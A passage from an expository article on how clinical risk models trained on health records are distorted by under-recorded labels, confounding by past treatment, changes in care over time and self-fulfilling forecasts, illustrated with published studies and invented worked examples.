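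Hospitals often don't enter billing codes for sepsis when patients have it. *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data* cites a study in which administrative data put the sepsis rate among inpatients at 1.0% to 1.4%, while experts who reviewed the records put it at 4.1%. A forecast perfectly calibrated to such codes would, on average, give about a quarter to a third of the true risk.

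### Spending as a stand-in for need

Large American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. However, the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical spending from insurance claims. They did not include race as an input. The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

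The score was well calibrated as a forecast of spending for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients' care $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The gap arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate forecast of spending therefore had to underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes of the lower spending, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of medicine, and the way physicians treat Black patients. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below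 it, the Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the outcome. When the outcome was spending, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, 26.7% were Black. The second model was worse at forecasting cost: the patients in its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the spending model.

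The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses, so it partly depends on the care patients received. If physicians diagnose Black patients less often, the true gap in health is wider than the researchers estimated. Blood pressure and laboratory values showed a gap in the same direction, which makes the main finding hard to dismiss. Physicians' judgement corrected little of the bias. They could decide whether to enrol patients with scores above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

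A deep network would not have solved this problem. Trained on the same outcome, it would only have forecast spending more accurately.

### Outcomes known only for the tested

For some conditions, the record shows the outcome only if a clinician looked for it. Suppose physicians test 100 of 1,000 visitors for a blocked artery and find 20 blockages. A developer who leaves out the untested visitors gets a risk of 20%, and one who counts them as healthy gets 2%. Given only these data, the true risk could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the 900 untested visitors has a blockage, to 92%, if all of them do.

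*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) uses data from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. Physicians sent about 3% of the patients for a stress test or catheterization, in which a cardiologist examines the coronary arteries from the inside. The researchers trained a model on the tested patients and counted a test as positive if it led to a stent or bypass surgery, so a positive result also depended partly on a cardiologist's decision.

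The model's forecasts were far too high for untested patients. Physicians had found 266 blockages in the held-out data, and the forecasts implied 2,738 more among untested high-risk patients, which the researchers consider implausible. The physicians had information that the model lacked, such as the ECG. When the researchers used a deep network to add the ECG traces, the forecast risk fell for 97.5% of patients with an ECG, including all the untested patients with the highest forecasts.

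The study followed untested patients for 30 days instead of guessing their missing test results, and counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart damage or blockages that clinicians found late. Of all untested patients, 1.1% had such an event, below the 2% at which clinical rules call for considering a test. Among the 0.15% with the highest forecasts, 15.6% did. The model had overestimated the number of missed blockages, but it had found some patients who were in danger.

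The 30-day outcome is better than a test result because it exists for untested patients too, but it still depends partly on care, because the researchers could count events other than deaths only if the patient came back to the same health system. A comparison of shifts gives stronger evidence. Some emergency teams test more readily than others, and patients mostly can't choose which team is on duty. Among high-risk patients, those who arrived during the shifts of teams that tested more had 34.7% fewer deaths over the following year.

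### Better labels and what they cost

One remedy is to ask experts. For *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022), senior physicians in a German intensive care unit filled in a short questionnaire about every patient each afternoon, completing 7,291 in a year. Compared with these judgements, automatic criteria based on cultures, antibiotics and organ failure detected about 70% of sepsis, and only about 55% when detecting its onset. The labels also let developers avoid circular forecasts, in which a model receives the same measurements that define the outcome and partly reconstructs the definition.

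Expert labels take up senior physicians' time every day, and they remain opinions. When two physicians rated the same patient, they agreed almost perfectly on whether sepsis was present but only slightly on whether they suspected an infection, which is what the automatic criteria are meant to infer. Expert labeling also suits intensive care better than other settings, because physicians there examine every patient. If a patient never saw a doctor, the chart gives an expert no basis for a label.

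Measuring the outcome in everyone, as UK Biobank did with blood tests, removes the clinician's decision from the label. But testing people who feel well costs money, the disease needs a reliable test, and a single measurement can mislead. Jeong and colleagues use the enrolment tests as a benchmark for what is lost by relying on recorded labels, since an ordinary hospital has no comparable data.

A cheaper approach is to model the under-recording. Positive-unlabelled learning treats a missing code as unknown instead of as proof of health. The simplest version assumes that every sick person has the same chance c of getting a code, so that

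P(disease | history) = P(code | history) / c

In the example with groups A and B, clinicians coded 138 of the 240 sick people, so c is 0.575. Dividing the forecasts of 9.0% and 4.8% by c gives 15.7% and 8.3%. The average is now right, but group A still appears to have almost twice the risk of group B. Dividing by each group's own chance of a code (0.75 and 0.40) would give the correct 12% for both, but those chances can't be worked out from the codes alone. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* notes that the assumption of equal chances often fails because patients with more severe symptoms are more likely to get a code.

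Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, use outside knowledge to compensate for the missing outcomes. They fix the overall share of people with the disease at a figure from public health research. They also assume that at least one characteristic, such as height, affects who gets tested only through its effect on risk. In simulated data, both constraints made the estimates more precise and generally more accurate. They applied the method to breast cancer in 54,746 younger women from UK Biobank, most of whom would not normally have a mammogram.

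*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses patients' test histories to correct for differences in how often clinicians test each group. Its hidden Markov model assumes that each person moves from no disease to an early stage and then a late one, and that only a test reveals the stage. If clinicians tend to find a group's cases late, the model infers that they test that group too rarely. It then estimates how many diagnoses there would have been if clinicians had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group.

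In British records of kidney disease, people with diabetes were monitored most closely, and their odds of having a urine test in any six months were ten times as high as other people's. An uncorrected model forecast too few diagnoses for patients without diabetes. If they had been tested at the higher rate, there would have been an estimated 1.55 cases for every one it predicted. The correction brought this ratio to 1.01, but nobody tested these patients at the higher rate, so the comparison presumably relies on the hidden Markov model's own estimates. The simulations are better evidence because the researchers knew the true answer, and there the correction improved the ratio from 1.34 to 1.02. The method assumes that tests are never wrong, that the disease never improves, and that testing rates stay constant over time for a given group and stage.

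Genetic data offer a check that doesn't depend on clinicians' decisions. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* describes a model trained on UCLA Health records that reached a sensitivity (the share of cases found) of 0.77 to 0.81 across four ethnic groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.53 for ordinary models. In three of the groups, the people it flagged also had higher genetic risk scores than those it didn't.

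These corrections could also be used with deep sequence models. Jeong and colleagues used boosted trees and logistic regression, but a sequence model could be trained on the same blood tests. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues need only a formula for the rate of new disease that they can fit by gradient methods. Neural networks are trained the same way, so a deep network could replace the formula, although it would rely on the same assumptions about who gets tested.

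## How past treatment distorts a risk forecast

Data on deaths depend less on what clinicians write down than data on other outcomes, but treatment still affects who dies. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year at 9%. The model learned from patients who took drugs and in some cases had operations, so 9% is the risk if physicians treat this patient much as they treated those patients. A physician deciding whether to prescribe one of those drugs wants to know the risk without it, which could be 12% or 40%.

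### Two risks for one patient

The usual-care forecast is a patient's risk of an outcome if clinicians go on treating patients as they did in the training data. It is written P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome and X is what the record contains about the patient on the day of the forecast. The forecast under a stated plan is the patient's risk if clinicians followed a named plan a, written P(Y if treated as a | X). The plan must cover the whole forecast period. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) gives the examples of never starting a treatment, and of starting it at once and continuing it.

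Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, estimated both for 2,045 Dutch patients with kidney failure who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007. Of these, 749 later received a transplant. They present the results for a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, as a doctor's answers to a patient's questions.

| Question | Answer for the next ten years |
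|---|---|
| How likely am I to die if nobody gets a transplant? | 59% to 62% |
| How likely am I to die if transplants go on as in recent years? | 43% |
| How likely am I to die before I get a transplant? | 34% |
| How likely am I to be alive and still without one? | 5% |

The usual-care forecast is 43%, and the forecast under a plan without transplants is at least 16 points higher. Both are sensible answers, but to different questions. (The model behind them used only age and type of dialysis to tell patients apart, and the researchers say it isn't meant for clinical use.)

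The usual-care forecast can be written as a sum over treatments:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(a | X) × P(Y | X, a)

Here P(a | X) is the share of similar patients who got treatment a, and P(Y | X, a) is how often the outcome occurred among them. The forecast therefore weights each treatment's outcome rate by how often clinicians chose that treatment. If surgeons had transplanted fewer kidneys, the 43% would have been higher, even though the patients would have been just as ill when they started dialysis.

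Models trained to predict the next event in a patient's record forecast risk under usual care by default, because the outcomes they learn from include the effects of treatment. Delphi-2M's input doesn't include prescriptions, so the heart attack rate it predicts for somebody with high cholesterol averages over the UK Biobank participants who took statins and those who didn't.

Confusing the two risks can lead to too little treatment. British physicians use QRISK3, a score for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, to help decide who should start a statin. Its developers studied people who weren't taking statins at the outset but ignored any statins they started later. Suppose a person's risk without a statin is 10.5%, that 40% of similar people start one, and that it cuts the risk by a quarter. The usual-care forecast is

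0.6 × 10.5% + 0.4 × 7.9% = 9.5%

If a model learns from patients who took statins, its forecast can fall below 10% for a similar person whose untreated risk is above 10%. A clinic that offers statins only above that threshold would then turn this person away. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (2017) also reports that ignoring treatments begun during follow-up made untreated risk look too low and led to too few people getting treatment.

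It is often unclear whether a published model estimates risk under usual care or risk without a particular treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that forecast death on dialysis. Five stopped following patients at transplant, which in effect targets the risk without transplants. Three counted deaths after a transplant, as a usual-care forecast should. Another three excluded transplant patients altogether, and the papers on the remaining five gave no information on how transplants were handled.

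### Treated and untreated patients are different patients

A model trained on which treatment each patient got can learn P(Y | X, a) and estimate the risk with and without the treatment. This corrects for past treatment only if treated and untreated patients with the same record were equally ill, but clinicians try to treat the sicker patients.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients because their records look alike. Half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Physicians can tell them apart at the bedside by how they look and breathe, but nobody records this. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 12% for the severe patients and from 10% to 4% for the mild ones. Physicians treat all the severe patients and 80% of the mild ones.

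| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 500, of whom 60 die | 400, of whom 16 die | 900, of whom 76 die (8.4%) |
| Untreated patients | None | 100, of whom 10 die | 100, of whom 10 die (10%) |
| Recorded deaths | 60 | 26 | 86 (8.6%) |
| Deaths if nobody had treatment | 250 | 50 | 300 (30%) |
| Deaths if everyone had treatment | 60 | 20 | 80 (8%) |

The usual-care forecast of 8.6% is correct. But a model that takes treatment as an input would predict a risk of death of 8.4% with treatment and 10% without, so the treatment would seem to prevent 1.6 deaths per 100 patients when it actually prevents 22.

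The error comes from how the calculation weights the two kinds of patient. If s stands for severity, then

P(Y | X, a) = Σ P(s | X, a) × P(Y | s, a)

P(Y if treated as a | X) = Σ P(s | X) × P(Y | s, a)

The upper line uses the mix of severe and mild patients among those who got treatment a. The lower line uses the mix in the whole group, because the plan would apply to everyone. Every severe patient was treated, so for "no treatment" the upper line gives 0 × 50% + 1 × 10% = 10%, while the lower gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The difference is due to confounding by indication, which means that the reason for treating a patient is also a reason to expect a bad outcome.

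The apparent benefit depends on both the drug and which patients physicians choose to treat. If they had treated only 20% of the mild patients, 64 of the 600 treated patients would have died (10.7%), compared with 40 of the 400 untreated (10%). The drug would then look harmful, although it works as well as before.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, used PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk built from the primary-care records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. They entered the details of a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes drugs to lower it. Her predicted five-year risk was 11%, and it fell to 8% when they changed only the drug entry to show that she wasn't taking them. The most likely explanation is that people on these drugs had previously had high blood pressure, which the model didn't include and which raises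 the risk by itself. The lower prediction is therefore not a reason for her to stop taking the drugs.

Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. Surgeons presumably prefer to transplant kidneys into patients fit enough for the operation, so dialysis patients who never get a transplant may be frailer than their age suggests. In their 2020 study, van Geloven and colleagues adjusted for other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, but any other reason behind the surgeons' choices would still distort the 59% to 62%.

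Restricting the data to patients who all had the same treatment doesn't remove the distortion, because physicians chose which patients got that treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* describes a review of 58 studies that forecast outcomes on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Every study included only patients who had been on the machine, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help decide whether to start it. A physician might use those models to predict how patients will fare on ECMO, but not how the same patients would fare without it.

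### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known example of this problem comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh that aimed to cut costs by finding pneumonia patients whom physicians could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died in hospital, but among the 30% that each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

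All these patients had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that using the forecasts for admission decisions requires assuming that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They considered a trial that assigned patients to home or hospital at random, but rejected it as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

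*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for producing readable if-then rules that learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Physicians regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the forecast would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

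*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), the early description of the rule-learning method, lists asthma among the inputs but doesn't mention the rule that asthma lowers risk, so the evidence for that rule comes from Caruana's later accounts. Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the same 14,199 patients with a model that adds up a separate, visible curve for each input, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects nobody had noticed in the 1990s.

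The explanation for the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma is less certain than the pattern itself. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalled that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real and suggested that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and get to a hospital sooner. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) is compatible with that explanation. It followed 4,079 people with pneumonia, 139 of whom had asthma. Those with asthma were nine years younger on average and had less severe pneumonia on admission, and their mortality was similar to that of the other patients.

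Patients with asthma may have done well because their pneumonia was mild when they arrived, in which case many could have recovered at home, or because they received intensive care, in which case sending them home would have killed some of them. The 2015 model took account of age and many signs of severity, so mildness could explain their results only through something those inputs missed. But the hospital data include no patients treated at home and fit both explanations equally well.

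*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the mistake as a mismatch of targets, because the models forecast death under the care each patient received, while the project wanted the risk if all patients received care of the same quality. That risk would have ranked patients more fairly by how ill they were. However, the decision the project had in mind depends on the risk of death at home.

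Deleting asthma from the inputs wouldn't give that figure. Caruana argues that the problem is in the data and that removing variables can't solve it. Other inputs, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, would contain some of the same information, and a patient with asthma would get roughly the risk of a similar patient without it, which may still be too low. Caruana and colleagues prefer to keep the input and let experts edit its curve, setting the effect of asthma to zero or making it positive. This prevents the worst mistake, but the experts must estimate the size of the effect from their own knowledge.

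The 1990s team didn't use its neural networks on patients, although on one of the project's datasets they had reached an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Both kinds of model had learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could have fixed this in the networks, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression, where they could change the asthma weight by hand. A deep sequence model would be even harder to correct this way, because traces of asthma would be spread over years of inhaler prescriptions, clinic visits and breathing tests.

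### When a treatment changes the next test

The examples so far give each patient one treatment decision, but in practice clinicians treat, look at the result and treat again. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose blood pressure improves after intravenous fluids. The improvement affects whether the clinician then gives a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. The same thing happens over years in type 2 diabetes, where each HbA1c result reflects earlier drugs and influences the choice of later ones.

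The blood pressure reading now has two roles. It is a confounder for the vasopressor, because low pressure leads clinicians to give the drug and also makes death more likely, so a fair comparison has to adjust for it. It is also a mediator for the fluids, meaning that they act through it, so adjusting for it hides their effect.

Suppose 2,000 patients arrive with sepsis and a coin toss decides who gets fluids, so the two groups start out equally ill. An hour later, blood pressure is low in 20% of those who got fluids and 60% of those who didn't. Half of the patients with low pressure then get a vasopressor, and nobody else does. The risk of death is 40% for patients with low pressure who don't get the vasopressor, 20% for those who do, and 10% for patients with normal pressure.

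A researcher wants to know what effect fluids would have if no vasopressor followed. The table shows the true effect and two ordinary estimates of it from the records.

| Risk of death without a vasopressor | Fluids | No fluids | Apparent benefit of fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk if nobody got a vasopressor | 16% | 28% | 12 points |
| Comparing patients with the same blood pressure | 40% if low, 10% if normal | 40% if low, 10% if normal | None |
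| Ignoring blood pressure | 13.3% | 22.9% | 9.5 points |

The usual adjustment for blood pressure, comparing patients with the same reading, makes the fluids look useless because they work by raising blood pressure, which the comparison holds fixed. Ignoring blood pressure underestimates the risk in both groups, because clinicians gave the vasopressor to half of the patients with low pressure, which removed them from the comparison.

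The true risks come from averaging over the blood pressures that would follow each choice of fluids:

fluids: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

no fluids: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%

This calculation gives the expected result of each step, and methods for estimating risk under a stated treatment plan extend it over many steps.

Ordinary adjustment can even reverse a treatment's apparent effect. Suppose some of these patients have an unrecorded weak heart, which lowers blood pressure and makes death more likely. A patient whose pressure stays low despite fluids probably has a weak heart, while one whose pressure is low without fluids may simply have needed them. Among patients with low pressure, those given fluids will therefore die more often, and the fluids will seem to be the cause.

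*The risks of risk assessment* describes a model, based on the records of more than 17 million British adults, that associated current smoking with a lower risk of death from covid-19. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so part of the harm of smoking was attributed to the disease. People who have respiratory disease but never smoked may also be more genetically prone to it, and if the same genes raise the risk from covid-19, smokers with the disease look safer by comparison. The model's developers warned against interpreting it causally, but policymakers in France came close to excluding smokers from the groups they advised to shield.

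None of this makes a sequence model wrong about what it was trained to forecast. Once a nurse has measured a patient's blood pressure, a forecast for that patient should use the reading. In the invented example without the weak hearts, it hardly matters whether fluids produced that reading. The mistake is to treat the way a forecast changes with an earlier treatment as the effect of that treatment. Feng and colleagues warn that a model that treats a drug as just another input can forecast recorded outcomes very well and still be systematically wrong about what the drug does.

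### What a longer history and a larger model can repair

More history helps when the reason for a treatment is somewhere in the record. PREDICT lacked earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which a model given twenty years of readings and diagnoses would have. That model could compare people on blood-pressure drugs with untreated people who had a similar past, which should shrink the misleading gap between 11% and 8%. A larger model can also pick up combinations of signs that a simple formula misses, such as a moderately fast pulse that worries physicians only in patients on certain drugs. Deep sequence models have both advantages over older risk scores, in which some of the confounding is there because developers used only a handful of inputs.

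Longer patient histories still lack information that nobody recorded. Feng and colleagues mention informal impressions of frailty, family wishes that never reach the chart, and unspoken judgements of how ill somebody is. The bedside signs in the example of the 1,000 flagged patients also went unrecorded. However large the network, training it on more such patients would only give more precise estimates of the same two death rates, 8.4% for treated patients and 10% for untreated patients. Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network's error levelled off after about 3,000 training patients. More records from the same hospitals would have included more patients with asthma who had been in intensive care.

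Now suppose the hospital starts to record severity. The model can then compare treated and untreated mild patients, and it correctly estimates their risk as 10% without treatment and 4% with it. But the records contain no untreated severe patients. The flagged group's untreated risk would be 5% if all its severe patients would survive without treatment, and 55% if they would all die. The true figure is 30%, but the records are equally consistent with any value in that range.

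Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, or overlap. It requires that clinicians sometimes chose each of the treatments in question for every kind of patient. Strict protocols violate it, because if a hospital always starts dialysis above a certain creatinine level, its records can't show how patients above that level do without dialysis. The Pittsburgh data are the extreme case, because they included no pneumonia patients at home.

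Long sequences make overlap scarcer. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 possible treatment histories, and twenty allow more than a million. With twenty decisions, even the 6.7 million patients in the Columbia University records used for ORA would average about six per history, and in practice most would have one of the few histories that physicians favour. A network can still produce a forecast for a rare history by assuming that it resembles common ones. That may be reasonable for two similar doses of a drug, but it is risky for a treatment that clinicians deliberately avoid in similar patients.

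The two requirements are also in tension. The more completely a record captures the reasons for treatment, the better a model can predict which treatment a patient got, and the harder it is to find similar patients who were treated differently. A record that captured every reason would remove the confounding, but if clinicians also decided consistently, there would be no such patients to compare. Van Geloven and colleagues conclude in their 2024 paper that these problems are structural and can't be solved with computing power.

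Some of the most recent models can simulate a patient's future after a chosen treatment, which makes this distortion easy to overlook. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) review these systems in *Medical world models in healthcare* and stress that forecasting the course of a disease, simulating it under a treatment and comparing treatments are different abilities. A simulator that has learned from ordinary records how patients fared after a drug will reproduce the confounding in those records, however realistic the simulated patients look.

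### Where the usual-care forecast is the right one

Many uses of a forecast don't require knowing what would happen under a different treatment. A manager who expects 1,000 patients like the flagged group next year should plan for 86 deaths and 900 courses of treatment. The disease's 30% risk without treatment would be a poor basis for planning, since physicians will prevent most of those deaths. *The risks of risk assessment* names care planning and psychological support for patients as proper uses of such forecasts. For a dialysis patient who asks how likely they are to die within ten years, 43% is a better answer than 59% to 62%, because the patient may well get a transplant.

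Caruana argues that an insurer estimating how many pneumonia patients will survive should use the lower predicted risk of death for people with asthma, because it is accurate as long as hospitals keep treating them aggressively. Using the same forecast to decide whom to admit is dangerous, because it could deny people with asthma the treatment that lowers their risk.

A usual-care forecast can also show who needs attention now. If a ward patient's risk is high despite the care such patients usually get, somebody should take another look. This is fairly safe when the forecast only adds attention, as with the CONCERN score, which hospitals displayed alongside their existing care. A patient with asthma and pneumonia might get a low score, but would go to intensive care anyway. Using the forecast becomes dangerous when staff treat a low score as a reason to do less.

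The forecast becomes inaccurate when someone uses it to change the treatment it depends on. Suppose a hospital saves money by withholding treatment from patients whose predicted risk is below 10%. Everyone in the flagged group has a forecast of 8.6%, so none of them are treated, and 300 of the next 1,000 patients die instead of 86.

A high risk score may justify a closer look, but it doesn't show whether more aggressive treatment would help, because the forecast is based on patients who had the usual treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. To spare people with end-stage cancer from radiotherapy that would do them little good, a hospital uses a survival forecast to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they don't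 get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it. The forecast ranks patients correctly by survival, but the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the people it would have helped most.

A usual-care forecast is more useful to a physician who wants to add a new drug to existing treatment. If a randomized trial has measured how much the drug lowers risk on top of the same usual care, the physician can start from the forecast and apply that reduction, because everything except the new drug stays the same. The forecast is the wrong starting point for a drug that many patients in the training data were already taking, since it already includes part of that drug's benefit.

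## What happens to the forecasts when care changes

A usual-care forecast is accurate only while usual care stays the same. In the constructed example, the model predicts that 8.6% of the 1,000 flagged patients will die, because it learned from a hospital that treated all the severely ill patients and most of the mildly ill ones. Suppose a second hospital adopts the model. It sees the same kind of patients and the treatment works equally well there, but it has fewer beds, so it treats half of the severely ill patients and none of the mildly ill ones.

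| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 250 | 30 |
| Severe, untreated | 250 | 125 |
| Mild, untreated | 500 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 205 (20.5%) |

The second hospital's death rate is more than twice the forecast. Checking the model's inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two hospitals have the same case mix and their records look alike. The first hospital would have the same problem if a staff shortage cut treatment there.

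The second hospital could collect its own outcomes and raise the forecast to 20.5%. That would be a good forecast under usual care until the hospital added beds, but it would still be well below the 30% risk without treatment. The apparent benefit of treatment also differs between the hospitals. At the second, 12% of treated and 23.3% of untreated patients die, a gap of 11 points. The gap was 1.6 points at the first, and the true benefit is 22 points at both.

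### Declines that researchers have measured

In 2008, the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data replaced its intensive-care record software, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the true years of treatment, which the public version of MIMIC-III hides to protect patients. They trained four kinds of model on data from 21,877 stays to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of each stay. For each test year, they retrained the models on all earlier data and tested them on that year's patients. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one.

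| Model | Original codes | Codes grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a recurrent network that also uses the gaps between measurements | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of the loss came from the change in how staff stored the data, since the patients didn't become harder to forecast overnight. Grouping 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts by hand, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate, prevented much of the loss. The two neural networks were no more robust to the change than logistic regression, and only GRU-D began to recover on the original codes, after about two years of new data.

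Most published tests would have missed this decline because they mix patients from all years. When Nestor and colleagues did the same, the random forest's AUROC on the original codes was 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when they tested it on future years. Newer studies often still split their data by patient, as Jing and colleagues did with ORA. ORA's good results at two hospitals therefore don't show how it would perform after a change in care.

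A gradual change in practice can be harder to see, because AUROC measures only how a model ranks patients. Two recent studies simulated running a model that forecasts at triage which emergency patients clinicians will admit. Changes in care affect these models directly because admission is a clinical decision. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model built on data from 2016 and 2017 had an AUROC of 0.860 on those years and an average of 0.875 from 2018 to 2023. But its average error in forecasting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022. The first error is misleadingly small because it comes from the data used to build the model, but an error of seven beds a day matters to a hospital manager.

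The second study, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, found that both measures worsened between 2019 and 2024 without retraining. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 and the daily bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6, because the model increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it rated as high risk. With weekly retraining, AUROC was 0.838 and the bed error was 1.78 in 2024. Monthly retraining worked nearly as well.

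The drop in performance also depends on which outcome a model predicts. In *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning*, drift lowered the AUROC of a model for acute kidney injury from 0.86 to 0.70, but models for readmission to intensive care lost only 0.01 to 0.03.

### Whether large pretrained models hold up better

Developers hope that a model pretrained on millions of records will learn enough about disease to stay accurate through such changes. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reported in 2023 that pretraining helped models keep their accuracy over time. However, according to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, pretrained models routinely lose substantial accuracy at a new institution, and some researchers now consider testing at the original site inadequate.

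*Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) tested how much of what a model learns in one country is useful in another. It compared a model pretrained on Taiwanese insurance records (NHIRD) with one pretrained on MIMIC-IV, after training both for three tasks on MIMIC-IV. The table gives the AUPRC, which is better suited to rare outcomes.

| Outcome | No pretraining | Pretrained in Taiwan | Pretrained on MIMIC-IV |
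|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.593 |
| Long stay | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.421 |

For death and long stays, pretraining in Taiwan gave about two thirds to three quarters of the benefit of pretraining on MIMIC-IV. For readmission, pretraining made little difference in either case.

*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports a similar result for EHR-FM, a model tested on Stanford patients. More than 20% of the medical codes didn't match between the health systems. After the researchers aligned the codes and gave EHR-FM a few local examples, it outperformed CLMBR, a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients.

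Both models were trained on local data before the test, as Doctor AI was when it moved from Sutter Health to MIMIC II. A model trained on local examples learns about the new hospital's care as well as its patients, so in the constructed example it would learn to predict 20.5%. The results therefore show that pretrained models are a good starting point, but not that they stay accurate when care changes and nobody adapts them.

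Few studies test a model without adapting it, and their results differ widely. Delphi-2M lost little accuracy in Denmark with its parameters unchanged. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) found substantial performance gaps when models trained on hospitals in the American Northeast and South were tested in the West and Midwest, and when models trained on patients up to 2021 were tested on later ones.

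The worst result comes from a much simpler task, estimating blood pressure from other record data. The model in *When Validation Fails* (2025) explained about a quarter of the variation at its own hospital (R² of 0.248), but at another institution its R² was −0.115, which is worse than guessing the average for everyone. Recalibration raised this only to 0.024. Both institutions had the input measurements, so missing data wasn't the problem. The researchers conclude that the links between these measurements and blood pressure differ by institution. The model wasn't a large pretrained one, so this result is weak evidence about those.

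Some tasks transfer well. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), a classifier built at one hospital found self-harm cases in that hospital's later triage notes almost as well as in the original test set (AUPRC of 0.881 against 0.887). It did about equally well at a second hospital without any adaptation, though less well on some measures at a third. The classifier may transfer well because it identifies self-harm from what a nurse has just written about the patient and doesn't have to forecast what clinicians will do next.

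### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Care can change for reasons unrelated to the model, but hospitals also introduce forecasts in order to change care. The forecast then affects the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction.

In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital uses a survival forecast to withhold treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, who would have benefited most from radiotherapy. To illustrate the effect on measured accuracy with invented numbers, suppose there are 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group are alive after six months. Without it, only 20% of the fast-growing group are alive.

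| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, slow-growing tumours | 300 | 300 |
| Alive, fast-growing tumours | 200 | 100 |
| AUROC of a forecast based on tumour growth | 0.60 | 0.71 |

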